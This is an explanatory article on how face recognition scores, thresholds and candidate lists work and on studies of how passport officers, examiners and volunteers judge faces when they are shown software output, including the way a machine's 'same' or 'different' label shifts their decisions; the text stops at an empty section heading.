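# How investigators combine face-matching scores with their own judgement

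## How a face search works and what the examiner has to decide

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and gives each pair a score for how similar they are. Police forces use it to try to identify strangers recorded by security cameras. Passport offices use it to find people applying under a second identity, and border agencies use it to check that travellers are carrying their own passports. At an automatic airport gate, the software normally makes the decision alone. In a police investigation, or when a gate rejects a traveller, a person compares the faces and decides whether they show the same person.

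The examiner has usually seen the software's output before comparing the faces. It may be a number, a verdict such as "match", or a row of faces in order of resemblance. By looking carefully, the examiner can catch a mistake in the output, but they can also miss the mistake or overturn a correct answer. The outcome depends partly on the examiner's skill and partly on how they interpret the output, so it helps to know how the software produces it.

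### From two photographs to one number

The software first finds the face in each photograph and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in roughly the positions the next step requires. A neural network (a very large formula with adjustable settings) then turns each face into a list of numbers, which engineers call a template or an embedding. Developers train the network on photographs of people whose identities they know, adjusting it until it produces similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The individual numbers don't correspond to everyday measurements such as the width of a nose.

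The software then compares the two lists and produces a single *similarity score*, where higher means more alike. Finally, if the score reaches a set *threshold*, the system reports a possible match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of this software. Grother (2026), in the NIST talk *Face Recognition*, describes the same sequence and adds that the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy.

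Developers mostly keep their comparison formulas to themselves, but cosine similarity is a common choice in published systems. It multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the lists (the length being the square root of the sum of the squares):

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score lies between −1 and 1. Real templates hold hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. If one photograph gives (1, 2, 2) and another of the same person gives (2, 1, 2), the products of the matching numbers add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each template has a vector length of 3, so the score is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. A stranger whose template is (2, −2, 1) scores 0 against the first photograph.

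A developer might want scores that are easier to read. Multiplying by 100 gives the first pair a score of 89. Stretching the range from −1 to 1 onto a scale from 0 to 100 gives the same pair 94 and the two strangers 50. The faces and the underlying arithmetic are the same in both cases.

An examiner can't interpret a score of 93 without knowing which system produced it. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and the right threshold often changes from one version of a product to the next. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 system from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 system from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because on either system fewer than one in two million pairs of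 different people score that high. A 2014 system from NEC gave the same pair 0.562, a higher number than Paravision's, but failed to match them.

A score of 93 does not mean there is a 93% chance that the faces belong to one person. NIST warns against reading any score as a probability. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) ran 78 pairs of faces through a research system with a threshold of 0.4. Different-person pairs scored between −0.12 and 0.39, and same-person pairs between 0.42 and 0.84. Someone who read a score of 0.47 as a 47% chance would have thought a match about as likely as not, but every pair in that set scoring above 0.4 showed one person.

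The score is also based only on the two photographs, whereas the chance that they show the same person depends partly on how they came to be compared. A traveller compared with their passport photo and a stranger found by searching a database of ten million might get the same score, but the traveller is far more likely to be the right person. A later section covers the likelihood ratio, which forensic scientists use to turn a score into a statement about the strength of the evidence.

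### One comparison or ten million

A passport check is a one-to-one comparison, or verification. The software compares the photograph in the passport with a live picture to check whether the person is the passport's holder. A one-to-many search, or identification, is used to find out who an unknown person is. The software compares a *probe image* of that person with every face in a database, called the *gallery*. The person may not be in the gallery.

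Searching is the harder task, according to NIST, because when the person is missing from the gallery, every stored face has to score low. One *look-alike*, a different person whose face happens to score high, is enough to spoil the result, and a larger gallery is more likely to contain one. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier work on this. In one of those studies, Pangelinan and colleagues found that adding people to a gallery raised the scores of wrong faces and left the scores of right faces about the same. Police databases tend to grow, so the highest-scoring wrong face gets more convincing over time.

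A search returns a *candidate list*, usually in order of score, and the system's owner can limit its length in two ways. Grother gives the example of a search whose eight best faces score 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. Under the first policy, the system returns a fixed number of faces, here eight, whatever their scores. Under the second, it returns only faces that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 3.0, the examiner sees only the first face, because the second falls 0.002 short.

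A search that returns a fixed number of candidates does so even when the person in the probe image is not in the gallery. The examiner then gets a *target-absent list*, with an innocent person ranked first. Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%. Only the examiner can reject every candidate. NIST still considers this the suitable kind of search for police work after a crime, because a person will review the candidates anyway and a low score may belong to the right person in a bad photograph. It reserves score thresholds for uses such as aircraft boarding, where false alarms must be rare and staff seldom intervene.

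In practice the two policies can blend. Grother describes a version from the search company Clearview AI in which a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The user may then lower it to 42, and two leads appear, at 43.1 and 42.8. Both faces had scored too low for the first threshold. Police guidance commonly treats any such face as an *investigative lead*, which may direct an inquiry but does not establish who the person is.

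### How often the software is wrong

Three error rates matter for what follows. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone at or above the threshold. The *miss rate* is the share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold or, for searches, the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them at or above it. NIST calls the first kind of miss rate the false non-match rate and the second the false negative identification rate. Raising the threshold lowers the false match and false positive identification rates but raises the miss rate, so a miss rate means little without the false match rate at the same threshold.

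NIST continuously tests one-to-one face-matching software and lists one system per developer. In October 2026, it listed 451 systems. *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by Neurotechnology, which has a system in the test, gives the best and median miss rates from that month's table.

| Photographs in each pair | False match rate | Best miss rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
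| Visa portrait and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and unattended kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The software hardly ever misses a person when it has a good portrait. In the kiosk row, at the same false match rate as for mugshots, the best system misses about seventeen times as many people and the median system about thirty times as many. The people in the kiosk photographs were cooperating, though many were photographed from above and some were partly out of frame. Footage of a thief from a shop's ceiling camera gives the software even less to work with.

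There is no single error rate for poor camera stills, since they are poor in so many ways, but the available figures are bad. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) cites false positive identification rates above 20% for systems that are nearly perfect on clean images. Blur does more than hide the right person. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels scoring high against a stranger's, and turning the head raises false matches and misses together. A threshold that suits portraits may thus be too lenient for exactly the images that detectives have. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus* doubts that anyone can fix this by adjusting the threshold, because each mix of image quality, gallery and population would need its own setting and nobody knows the mix in advance. (Error rates also differ between demographic groups at one threshold, which the section on the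 UK police database takes up.)

The best published absolute figures for searches date from early 2023. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* reports that the leading system then missed 0.12% of people in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* identifies the system as IDEMIA's. The lowest miss rate today is probably lower still. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest entry leads NIST's 12-million search and makes over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa and border photographs.

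Most of the recent progress has been on difficult images. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk from the developer ROC, compared the leading systems in NIST's tests with those of three years before. Accuracy on mugshots had barely changed, but errors on faces at steep angles had fallen by more than two thirds. Given a side view and a gallery of 1.6 million, several systems now rank the right person first about 95% of the time. Grother ran a similar test with a 2004 portrait of himself, placed among 12 million other people. In 2026, systems matched a full-profile photograph of him to the portrait with a high score, though nearly all of the ten systems he tried still failed on a few of his other pictures.

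The false match rate is easy to confuse with the false positive identification rate, but the two differ enormously in large galleries. If each comparison with a stranger has the same small chance f of a false match, independently of the rest, then a search of N faces has a false positive identification rate of 1 − (1 − f)^N. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million faces is almost certain to produce a false alarm. Holding false alarms to 0.3% of searches in a gallery that size requires a false match rate of about one in four billion. The formula is only approximate because real galleries contain twins, relatives and people enrolled twice under different names, but the scale of the gap is right.

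### The people who judge the faces

*Facial examiners* are trained specialists who may spend weeks or months comparing one set of images, often for court. *Facial reviewers* have less training and check system results quickly. A passport officer, for example, may have only 40 to 70 seconds for each traveller. *Super-recognisers* have an exceptional natural ability to tell faces apart and may have no training.

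Comparing unfamiliar faces is harder than most people expect. Hua and colleagues put the average person's error rate at 20% to 30% on standard tests, even with good photographs. They add that examiners reliably do better than novices, but other professionals with experience of the task may not.

Researchers usually ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used a seven-point scale from −3 (absolutely certain that these are different people) through 0 (not sure) to +3 (absolutely certain that this is the same person). Hua and colleagues used six points, with "definitely", "probably" and "guess" on each side and no neutral middle, so everyone had to choose a side.

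Ratings let us separate two things that a count of errors mixes up. *Sensitivity* is how well somebody tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and the *criterion* is how much resemblance they require before answering "same". For example, an imaginary examiner rates eight pairs on the seven-point scale, giving the four same-person pairs +3, +2, +1 and −1, and the four different-person pairs +1, −1, −2 and −3. The number of errors depends on the lowest rating the examiner counts as "same".

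| Lowest rating that counts as "same" | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| +1 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| −1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Further down the table, the examiner catches more culprits but also accuses more innocent people, even though the examiner's ability and ratings don't change. Plotting the middle column on the vertical axis and the last column on the horizontal axis, for every possible line, gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it, the *AUC*, measures sensitivity regardless of the criterion. It is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair has a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting half. Here, the same-person pair has the higher rating in 13 of the 16 possible combinations and ties in 2, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing would give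 an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

When researchers have only yes-or-no answers, they estimate sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of same-person pairs a person accepts, F is the share of different-person pairs they accept, and z converts a share into a distance on a bell curve. Someone who accepts 80% of same-person pairs and 10% of different-person pairs has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The criterion is −½[z(H) + z(F)], here 0.22, which is slightly strict. Sensitivity and criterion can vary separately. Super-recognisers have higher sensitivity than the general public, as Howard and colleagues note, and on hard pairs they also apply a stricter criterion.

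Job titles are a weak guide to how accurately people compare faces. Grother summarises a 2018 comparison by Phillips and colleagues in which examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers had statistically indistinguishable accuracy, measured by AUC. Scores varied widely within each group, and most of the groups tested had at least one member with a perfect score. The best software of 2017 beat most of the people tested, and software has improved since.

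Grother says that software is better than people at matching unfamiliar faces, especially people who are tired, hurried or untrained, but that people may still do better in a few situations. They are very good at recognizing faces they know well. If the image is clear enough, they can sometimes tell twins or siblings apart. They can also rule somebody out conclusively by finding a small feature, such as a scar or a mole, that appears in only one of the two photographs. An investigator also has the case file, and a record that a candidate was in prison on the day of the crime outweighs any resemblance.

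The examiner's decision depends on the kind of output. With a single pair, the examiner answers "same" or "different", or declines to decide. With a list of eight, the examiner must first decide whether the right person is on it. The examiner can miss the right face, choose a wrong one when the right one is present, or choose someone from a list that doesn't include the right person. Passport officers often make all of these errors, as the next section shows.

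### Why a face above the threshold is usually the wrong one

The following numbers are illustrative. A police force searches a gallery of 10 million people at a threshold where the false match rate is one in a million. Ten million comparisons at that rate put about 10 wrong faces above the threshold. Suppose the chance that the gallery contains the culprit is 0.5, and that the search finds a culprit who is there 95% of the time. The average search then also yields 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 right faces. Over many such searches, the right faces make up this share of everything above the threshold:

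0.475 / (0.475 + 10) ≈ 4.5%

That is the chance that a face picked at random from those above the threshold is the right one. The top-ranked face is more likely to be right, since correct matches tend to score higher than look-alikes, but the search is still far from identifying anyone.

Now an examiner goes through the faces, accepting 80% of the true candidates and 10% of the false ones. On average 0.475 × 0.8 = 0.38 right faces and 10 × 0.1 = 1 wrong face survive each search, and the share of accepted faces that are right becomes

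0.38 / (0.38 + 1) ≈ 28%

The examiner has multiplied the odds of a correct match by eight. Still, nearly three in four of the people accepted are innocent, and the examiner accepts an average of one innocent person per search.

A stricter threshold would raise the share of correct matches far more. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, only 0.1 wrong faces per search pass the threshold. If the search then finds 90% of enrolled culprits instead of 95%, about 82% of the faces above the threshold are correct before the examiner reviews them, and about 97% of those the examiner accepts are correct. With a good portrait, that improvement is clearly worth missing a few more culprits. With a blurred still, the stricter threshold might miss most of them, so police often search with a low threshold or none and have a person sort the results.

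All of this assumes that human and machine errors are independent, meaning that the examiner is no more likely to accept a wrong face because the software scored it high. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the ten wrong faces are the ten that most resemble the culprit out of ten million, so a person may well mistake them for the culprit too. If the examiner accepted 30% of them instead of 10%, the share of right answers would drop from 28% to about 11%. Second, the examiner has usually seen the software's score or verdict before judging, and may lean towards it. Later sections describe experiments on passport staff and volunteers that test the assumption.

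## Tests of passport officers choosing from a machine's shortlist

The worked example above assumed an examiner who accepts 80% of the right faces and 10% of the wrong ones. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured people's accuracy on real candidate lists. They tested users of the Australian Passport Office's fraud-detection software, which searches the portraits of existing passport holders for each new applicant's face. An officer then has to notice if one of the candidates is the applicant under another name.

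### Eight faces from a passport database

The researchers took real application photographs of people who had agreed to their use in research. For each photograph, a commercial system from Cognitec searched more than a million passport images and returned the eight highest-scoring faces. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with the applicant's previous passport photo, which was typically six to ten years older. They also shuffled the faces so that participants couldn't infer a face's rank from its position. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't on the list.

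Three groups took the main test, judging 180 lists each, with a limit of 18 seconds per list. One group, the facial reviewers, were passport officers with limited training who review candidate lists as one of many eligibility checks. Another, the facial examiners, were specialists who investigate the cases that reviewers flag, and some of them give evidence in court.

| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
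|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Facial reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The examiners scored 21 points higher than the reviewers, who did no better than members of the public. Answering "not there" all 180 times would have scored 50%, which is more than the reviewers managed. In an earlier experiment with no time limit, 36 students judged only 45% of the lists correctly for adult applicants and 39% for children, so the time limit doesn't seem to explain the low scores.

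The type of error matters, because a person who always answers "not there" never catches a fraud. When the applicant was on the list, the examiners found them about 18 percentage points more often than the other groups did. When the applicant was absent, the examiners accused an innocent person about 25 points less often. They wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everybody else, and their extra hits came from choosing the wrong face less often. The examiners seem to have been better at seeing that two similar faces belonged to different people. They weren't simply more reluctant to choose, since the groups' response criteria did not differ reliably.

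White wrote in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (Route Fifty, 2018) that the average person makes an error on half of the shortlists produced by a machine and chooses the wrong person 40% of the time. If both figures refer to all shortlists, about four in five errors involve choosing somebody innocent.

Matching faces were far more common in the test than they are at work. The test included 90 of them in forty minutes. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 60 lists a day, the average in this office, would meet a fraud about once every seven working days, even if every fraudster already had a passport under another name. In laboratory checks of photo ID, people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, so the researchers expect officers to have a lower detection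 rate at work than in the test.

### Why the software's shortlist is harder than random faces

Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like an applicant to fool a careful person. About one in 12,500 lists of eight randomly chosen faces would include such a look-alike. But a database of a million passports would contain about ten of them, and a good system would rank them at the top. All eight faces on the officer's shortlist could therefore be hard to reject.

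White and colleagues found signs of this in their results. In an older experiment by Bruce and colleagues, researchers built the line-ups by hand from a small set of young men, and people made errors on about 30% of them. Those photographs were taken minutes apart, so some of the extra difficulty of the passport lists must come from ageing. But ageing can only explain errors on lists that include an old photo of the applicant. People also did badly on lists without one, and White and colleagues attribute those errors to the look-alikes the software had found.

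A second sign came from the applicants' ethnicity. People usually find it harder to match faces of an ethnic group other than their own, yet participants did slightly better with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%). White and colleagues suggest this may be because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had far more faces to draw on when it searched for a Caucasian applicant's look-alikes. This explanation is consistent with *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, which says that accuracy depends most on how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. For example, doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women.

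### Passport officers without the software

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 30 officers at the Sydney passport office on comparisons that involved no search. Student volunteers walked up to the officers' desks and handed over numbered cards. For each card, the officer typed in the number, saw a photograph for ten seconds, and decided whether it showed the person standing there. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

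This test should have been easy. The photographs were only days old, and the researchers had at most 17 students of the right sex to choose from for each impostor photo, whereas a real fraudster can look for a much better double.

The volunteers couldn't come back for a second round, so there is no student score to compare with the 14%. Two years later, the researchers gave 27 officers and 38 students pairs of photographs to compare at their own pace. The officers took much longer but were not significantly more accurate overall. The two groups together correctly judged 71% of the same-person pairs and 89% of the different-person pairs. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs, officers scored 79% and the general population 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

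The two studies differ in too many ways for the gap between their error rates to measure the effect of the software. Still, officers who struggle with the closest lookalike among 17 students will struggle more with the eight closest lookalikes among a million strangers. The passport office would hardly do better without the search, though, because no officer could look through a million portraits for a duplicate.

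### Ten, fifty or a hundred candidates

An agency can decide how many faces its officers see. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, first on inexperienced people and then on experienced reviewers from the Australian government. In both groups, lists of 100 produced fewer hits and more false alarms. People also took longer and felt less confident.

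Accurate answers tended to come quickly. When people couldn't find a match in the list, they often guessed, and the guesses were poor. This isn't a reason for reviewers to hurry, because easy matches get fast answers and a reviewer who is still looking after a long time probably has a hard list. It would make sense to treat a slow "yes" with suspicion, or to pass it to a second person.

The case for a long list is that the right face may not be near the top. For an enrolled person, the chance of a correct identification is

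P(found) = P(on the list) × P(chosen, if on the list)

A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but the reviewer is less likely to pick them out. In a made-up example, a list of 10 includes the right person 90% of the time and the reviewer then finds them 60% of the time, so the system as a whole finds 54% of the people it should. If a list of 50 includes the right person 95% of the time but the reviewer then finds them only 50% of the time, the total falls to 47.5%. The longer list would find more people only if the reviewer's hit rate stayed above about 57%.

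Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If a reviewer had a 2% chance of mistaking each wrong face for the target, independently of the rest, they would make a false match 18% of the time with a target-absent list of 10 and 64% of the time with a list of 50. The real increase should be smaller, since faces further down the list look less like the probe image. But each added face is another chance for error, and it has no benefit if the person isn't in the gallery.

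The best shortlist length therefore depends on how well the software ranks faces. The 2015 study used Cognitec's system, which put the right person in the top eight about 90% of the time in a NIST test on 1.6 million mugshots. Current systems rank good portraits far more accurately, so a long list of passport photos adds work and look-alikes for very little gain. With a blurred camera still, the right face may be far down the ranking, so a longer list may be justified, although the reviewer also has the least detail to judge by.

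### What makes the specialists better

Length of service doesn't explain the examiners' advantage. The examiners had worked at the passport office for an average of 4.3 years, compared with 8.2 for the reviewers, although two examiners had long experience elsewhere. Neither study of passport officers found a link between length of service and accuracy, but with only seven examiners, the 2015 study was unlikely to detect one among them. White and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right, so they have little feedback to learn from.

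Ordinary training courses don't explain it either. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested people before and after four professional courses. Two one-hour online courses didn't improve students' performance. A half-day course didn't improve the performance of 204 staff at an Australian government agency, though 93% of them believed they had improved. A three-day course for British police staff, which introduced the feature-by-feature method that examiners use, raised scores on an easy test. On images typical of casework, the trainees scored 72% afterwards, compared with 71% for untrained students. Examiners get more training than this, including long mentoring by senior colleagues who tell them when they are wrong. Towler and colleagues think this may be where the skill develops, but they didn't test it.

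The remaining explanation is selection. The passport office had no formal selection test when White and colleagues ran the 2015 study, but people who are good with faces may have sought out the examiner's job or stayed in it. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, estimated how much a formal test could achieve. They gave 114 students several face recognition tests and, a week later, a version of the passport task with four candidates per list. Students who scored at least one standard deviation above average on the tests judged 77.9% of the lists correctly, against 70.5% for the whole group. This gain of about seven percentage points is only a third of the examiners' lead. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which is also where the examiners excelled.

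Stricter selection reduces errors more, but few people qualify. The review *Super‐recognizers* (2019) gives the example of an agency that tests 100 applicants. Only two or three would score more than two standard deviations above average. If the agency lowered the cutoff to one standard deviation, it could expect errors at work to fall from 25% to 17%.

People with exceptional natural ability can do as well as trained examiners. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave the passport task to seven untrained super-recognisers, who scored 76%. The examiners scored 69%, but the difference could easily be chance in groups this small. The two groups seem to use different methods. On another test, super-recognisers did well after seeing a pair of faces for two seconds, whereas examiners beat students only when they had thirty seconds. Yet the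 examiners won easily on the passport test, which allowed 18 seconds for eight faces, or a little over two seconds each. Perhaps they ruled out most faces at a glance and spent their time on one or two, or perhaps many of them were already good with faces before they were trained.

On a forensic proficiency test, nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors, and often answered "inconclusive" on the pairs that the super-recognisers got wrong. Towler and colleagues therefore suggest that super-recognisers should screen database searches and that examiners should handle cases that might go to court.

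Selection probably accounts for a good part of the examiners' advantage, and feedback and mentoring for some of the rest, but a group of seven is too small to show how much each contributes. More recent work hasn't separated these effects either. At the Unfamiliar Face Identification Group (2026) conference, Bethany Growns reported that forensic examiners beat novices on many tests of visual memory and fluid intelligence. This may reflect general aptitude, though the examiners included specialists in fingerprints and firearms.

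An agency can choose better staff without knowing the cause. In Balsdon and colleagues' study, the best predictor of a person's score on the passport task was their score a week earlier on the same task with different faces. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026) offers similar evidence, as several police officers who had missed the laboratory cut-off for super-recognisers excelled on a test built from real police images. Agencies can also combine several people's judgements. Averaging the ratings of three unselected students raised the AUC from 0.873 to 0.941, a bigger improvement than selection gave.

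### Whether the results hold for current software

The 2015 study used a Cognitec system that predates deep learning, the neural-network method behind current systems. Better software could make the officer's job easier by including the right person more often, but it also finds closer look-alikes. According to *What Happens to Accuracy*, Clothier and colleagues compared lists from older and newer matchers in 2024 and found that people did worse with the newer ones. They picked the right person less often when that person was on the list, and they rejected the whole list less often when nobody on it was right. People of the same ability may therefore make more errors with a current system's lists than the 2015 study found.

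Old software also stays in use for a long time. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* (2025) reports that police in New South Wales stopped using a Cognitec algorithm only that year. They had licensed it in 2011 and never updated it.

Recent tests of professionals show little about how well they choose from a current system's lists. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people at matching masked faces, but the test used 20 pairs of photographs, not search results. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) puts professional examiners' error rate on simulated searches at around 30%, even with better images than most criminal investigations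 have. It adds that many agencies don't require the people who run facial recognition searches to have any training in comparing faces, and that few of these people have any.

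## How a machine's verdict shifts a person's judgement of two faces

The passport officers in the main test couldn't see the software's ranking, but staff at work often see its result. An officer supervising automatic passport gates, for example, has a screen showing whether each traveller matched their passport. Several research groups have imitated this by putting the word "same" or "different" beside pairs of faces and measuring how the label changed people's answers. They tested students and members of the public, so the results apply most directly to staff with little training.

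### Labels that were mostly right

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments, each with 30 students at the University of Kent. Each student compared 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed different people. A label in the corner read "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. The researchers made up the labels so that 60% were right, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved.

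The first group knew that some labels were wrong and was told to ignore all the labels. The second group was told to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

| Instruction | Faces shown | Correct with a right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
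| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Even students who were trying to ignore the labels scored 8 or 9 points higher when the labels were right than when they were wrong. The gap was about twice as large among students who were checking the labels. They did worst when two different people were labelled "same", as would happen at a border if the gate accepted an impostor.

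For the third group, every label in the first two thirds of the test was right, and in the first third the students also learned after each answer whether they had been correct. In the final third, accuracy was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs. The 39-point figure is rough because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that part. Overall, though, this group did reliably worse with wrong labels than the group that had tried to ignore the labels. The design can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the long run of right labels, though a working officer with a good system would see such a run anyway.

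### Labels that carried no information

Since most of those labels were right, some reliance on them was sensible. Howard and colleagues instead used labels that were right only half the time. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who had made mistakes on easy pairs of celebrity faces. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs on the seven-point scale described earlier, where +3 means certainly the same person. One group saw no labels. The others believed that either a computer or a person had already judged each pair, and saw that judgement beside the faces. For each pair, half of the volunteers in these groups saw "same" and half saw "different".

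The table counts ratings of +1 or higher as "same".

| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

On average, volunteers rated a pair 0.39 points higher when it was labelled "same" than when it was labelled "different". Howard and colleagues also describe the shift as a full step on the scale, based on cut-offs near the middle, where volunteers who saw "same" gave ratings of +1 or higher about as often as volunteers who saw "different" gave ratings of 0 or higher. A label could therefore turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person".

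The supposed source of the label made almost no difference. A "same" label raised false acceptances by 8.7 points compared with a "different" label when volunteers thought it came from a computer, and by 8.3 points when they thought it came from a person. Yet beforehand, 18% of volunteers had said they didn't trust other people to identify somebody, while only 8% said this about computers. Similar shares, 53% and 56%, said they did trust them. What people say about trust may still predict how much they use a system. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people with more trust in automation gained more accuracy from a simulated system. That study compared individuals, whereas Howard and colleagues compared group averages.

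### A different criterion or worse eyesight

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that labels might draw attention away from the faces. If so, people's sensitivity, or ability to tell faces apart, should fall. Alternatively, people might see the faces just as well but require less resemblance after a "same" label and more after a "different" one, which would change only their criterion.

A made-up example shows how to tell these apart. Suppose someone judges 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs. In the standard bell-curve model, a person with sensitivity d′ and criterion c accepts a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of the same-person pairs and Φ(−d′/2 − c) of the different-person pairs, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

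| Situation | d′ | c | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 1.4 | 0 | 76 | 24 | 48 |
| "Same" label lowers the criterion | 1.4 | −0.3 | 84 | 34 | 50 |
| "Different" label raises the criterion | 1.4 | 0.3 | 66 | 16 | 50 |
| Any label distracts | 1.0 | 0 | 69 | 31 | 62 |

When a person's criterion for judging two faces a match shifts, their acceptance rates for same-person and different-person pairs rise or fall together, and the total number of errors hardly changes. A distraction brings the two rates closer together and produces many more errors.

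Howard and colleagues' results fit the criterion explanation. People accepted both matching and non-matching pairs more often when the pairs were labelled "same" than when they were labelled "different", and overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% with or without labels. Sensitivity was slightly lower with "same" labels, but the difference was well within the margin of error. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* reports a similar pattern: showing people only the system's verdict moved their criterion towards "match" and left their sensitivity about the same.

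A change in criterion doesn't reveal what people were thinking, however. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, point out that any habit of agreeing with an aid will look like a shifted criterion. Suppose someone copied the label on 7% of pairs and otherwise judged like the volunteers who saw no labels. When the label was "same", they would accept 72% of same-person pairs and 25% of different-person pairs; when it was "different", they would accept 65% and 18%. These figures are within a percentage point of the volunteers' actual rates. The volunteers may all have let every label influence them slightly, or they may have given up on an occasional hard pair and copied the label.

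The label may also have made the faces look more alike. If it made every pair seem more similar by the same amount, the calculation would show a lower criterion and unchanged sensitivity. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people rated candidates as looking more like a criminal when they believed the software had found a strong resemblance, although the researchers had assigned that information at random. If a label changes how a face looks, an examiner can't correct for it just by deciding to be stricter.

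### Harder images give the label more influence

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 150 new volunteers. The labels were again uninformative. For some volunteers, the researchers digitally added a mask to one face in each pair.

The criterion differed by 0.21 between the two labels when faces were uncovered, almost exactly as before, and by 0.45 when they were masked. Volunteers accepted 13% of masked different-person pairs labelled "different" and 33% of those labelled "same". Volunteers who saw masked faces were no less confident than those who saw whole faces, even though accuracy had fallen from about 80% to between 63% and 70%. An examiner's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how much the label influenced a decision.

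In a second study, with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues told volunteers how accurate the system supposedly was. With masked faces, the criterion shift was 0.25 for those who read that it was right 95% of the time and 0.16 for those who read 65%. Both shifts are smaller than the 0.45 in the earlier study, though only the 65% group differed reliably from it. This suggests that reminding people the system can make errors reduces the shift, even when the stated accuracy is high, but the comparison is between separate studies. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found no reliable difference in accuracy between people who read that a system was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy.

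### When it is rational to follow the label

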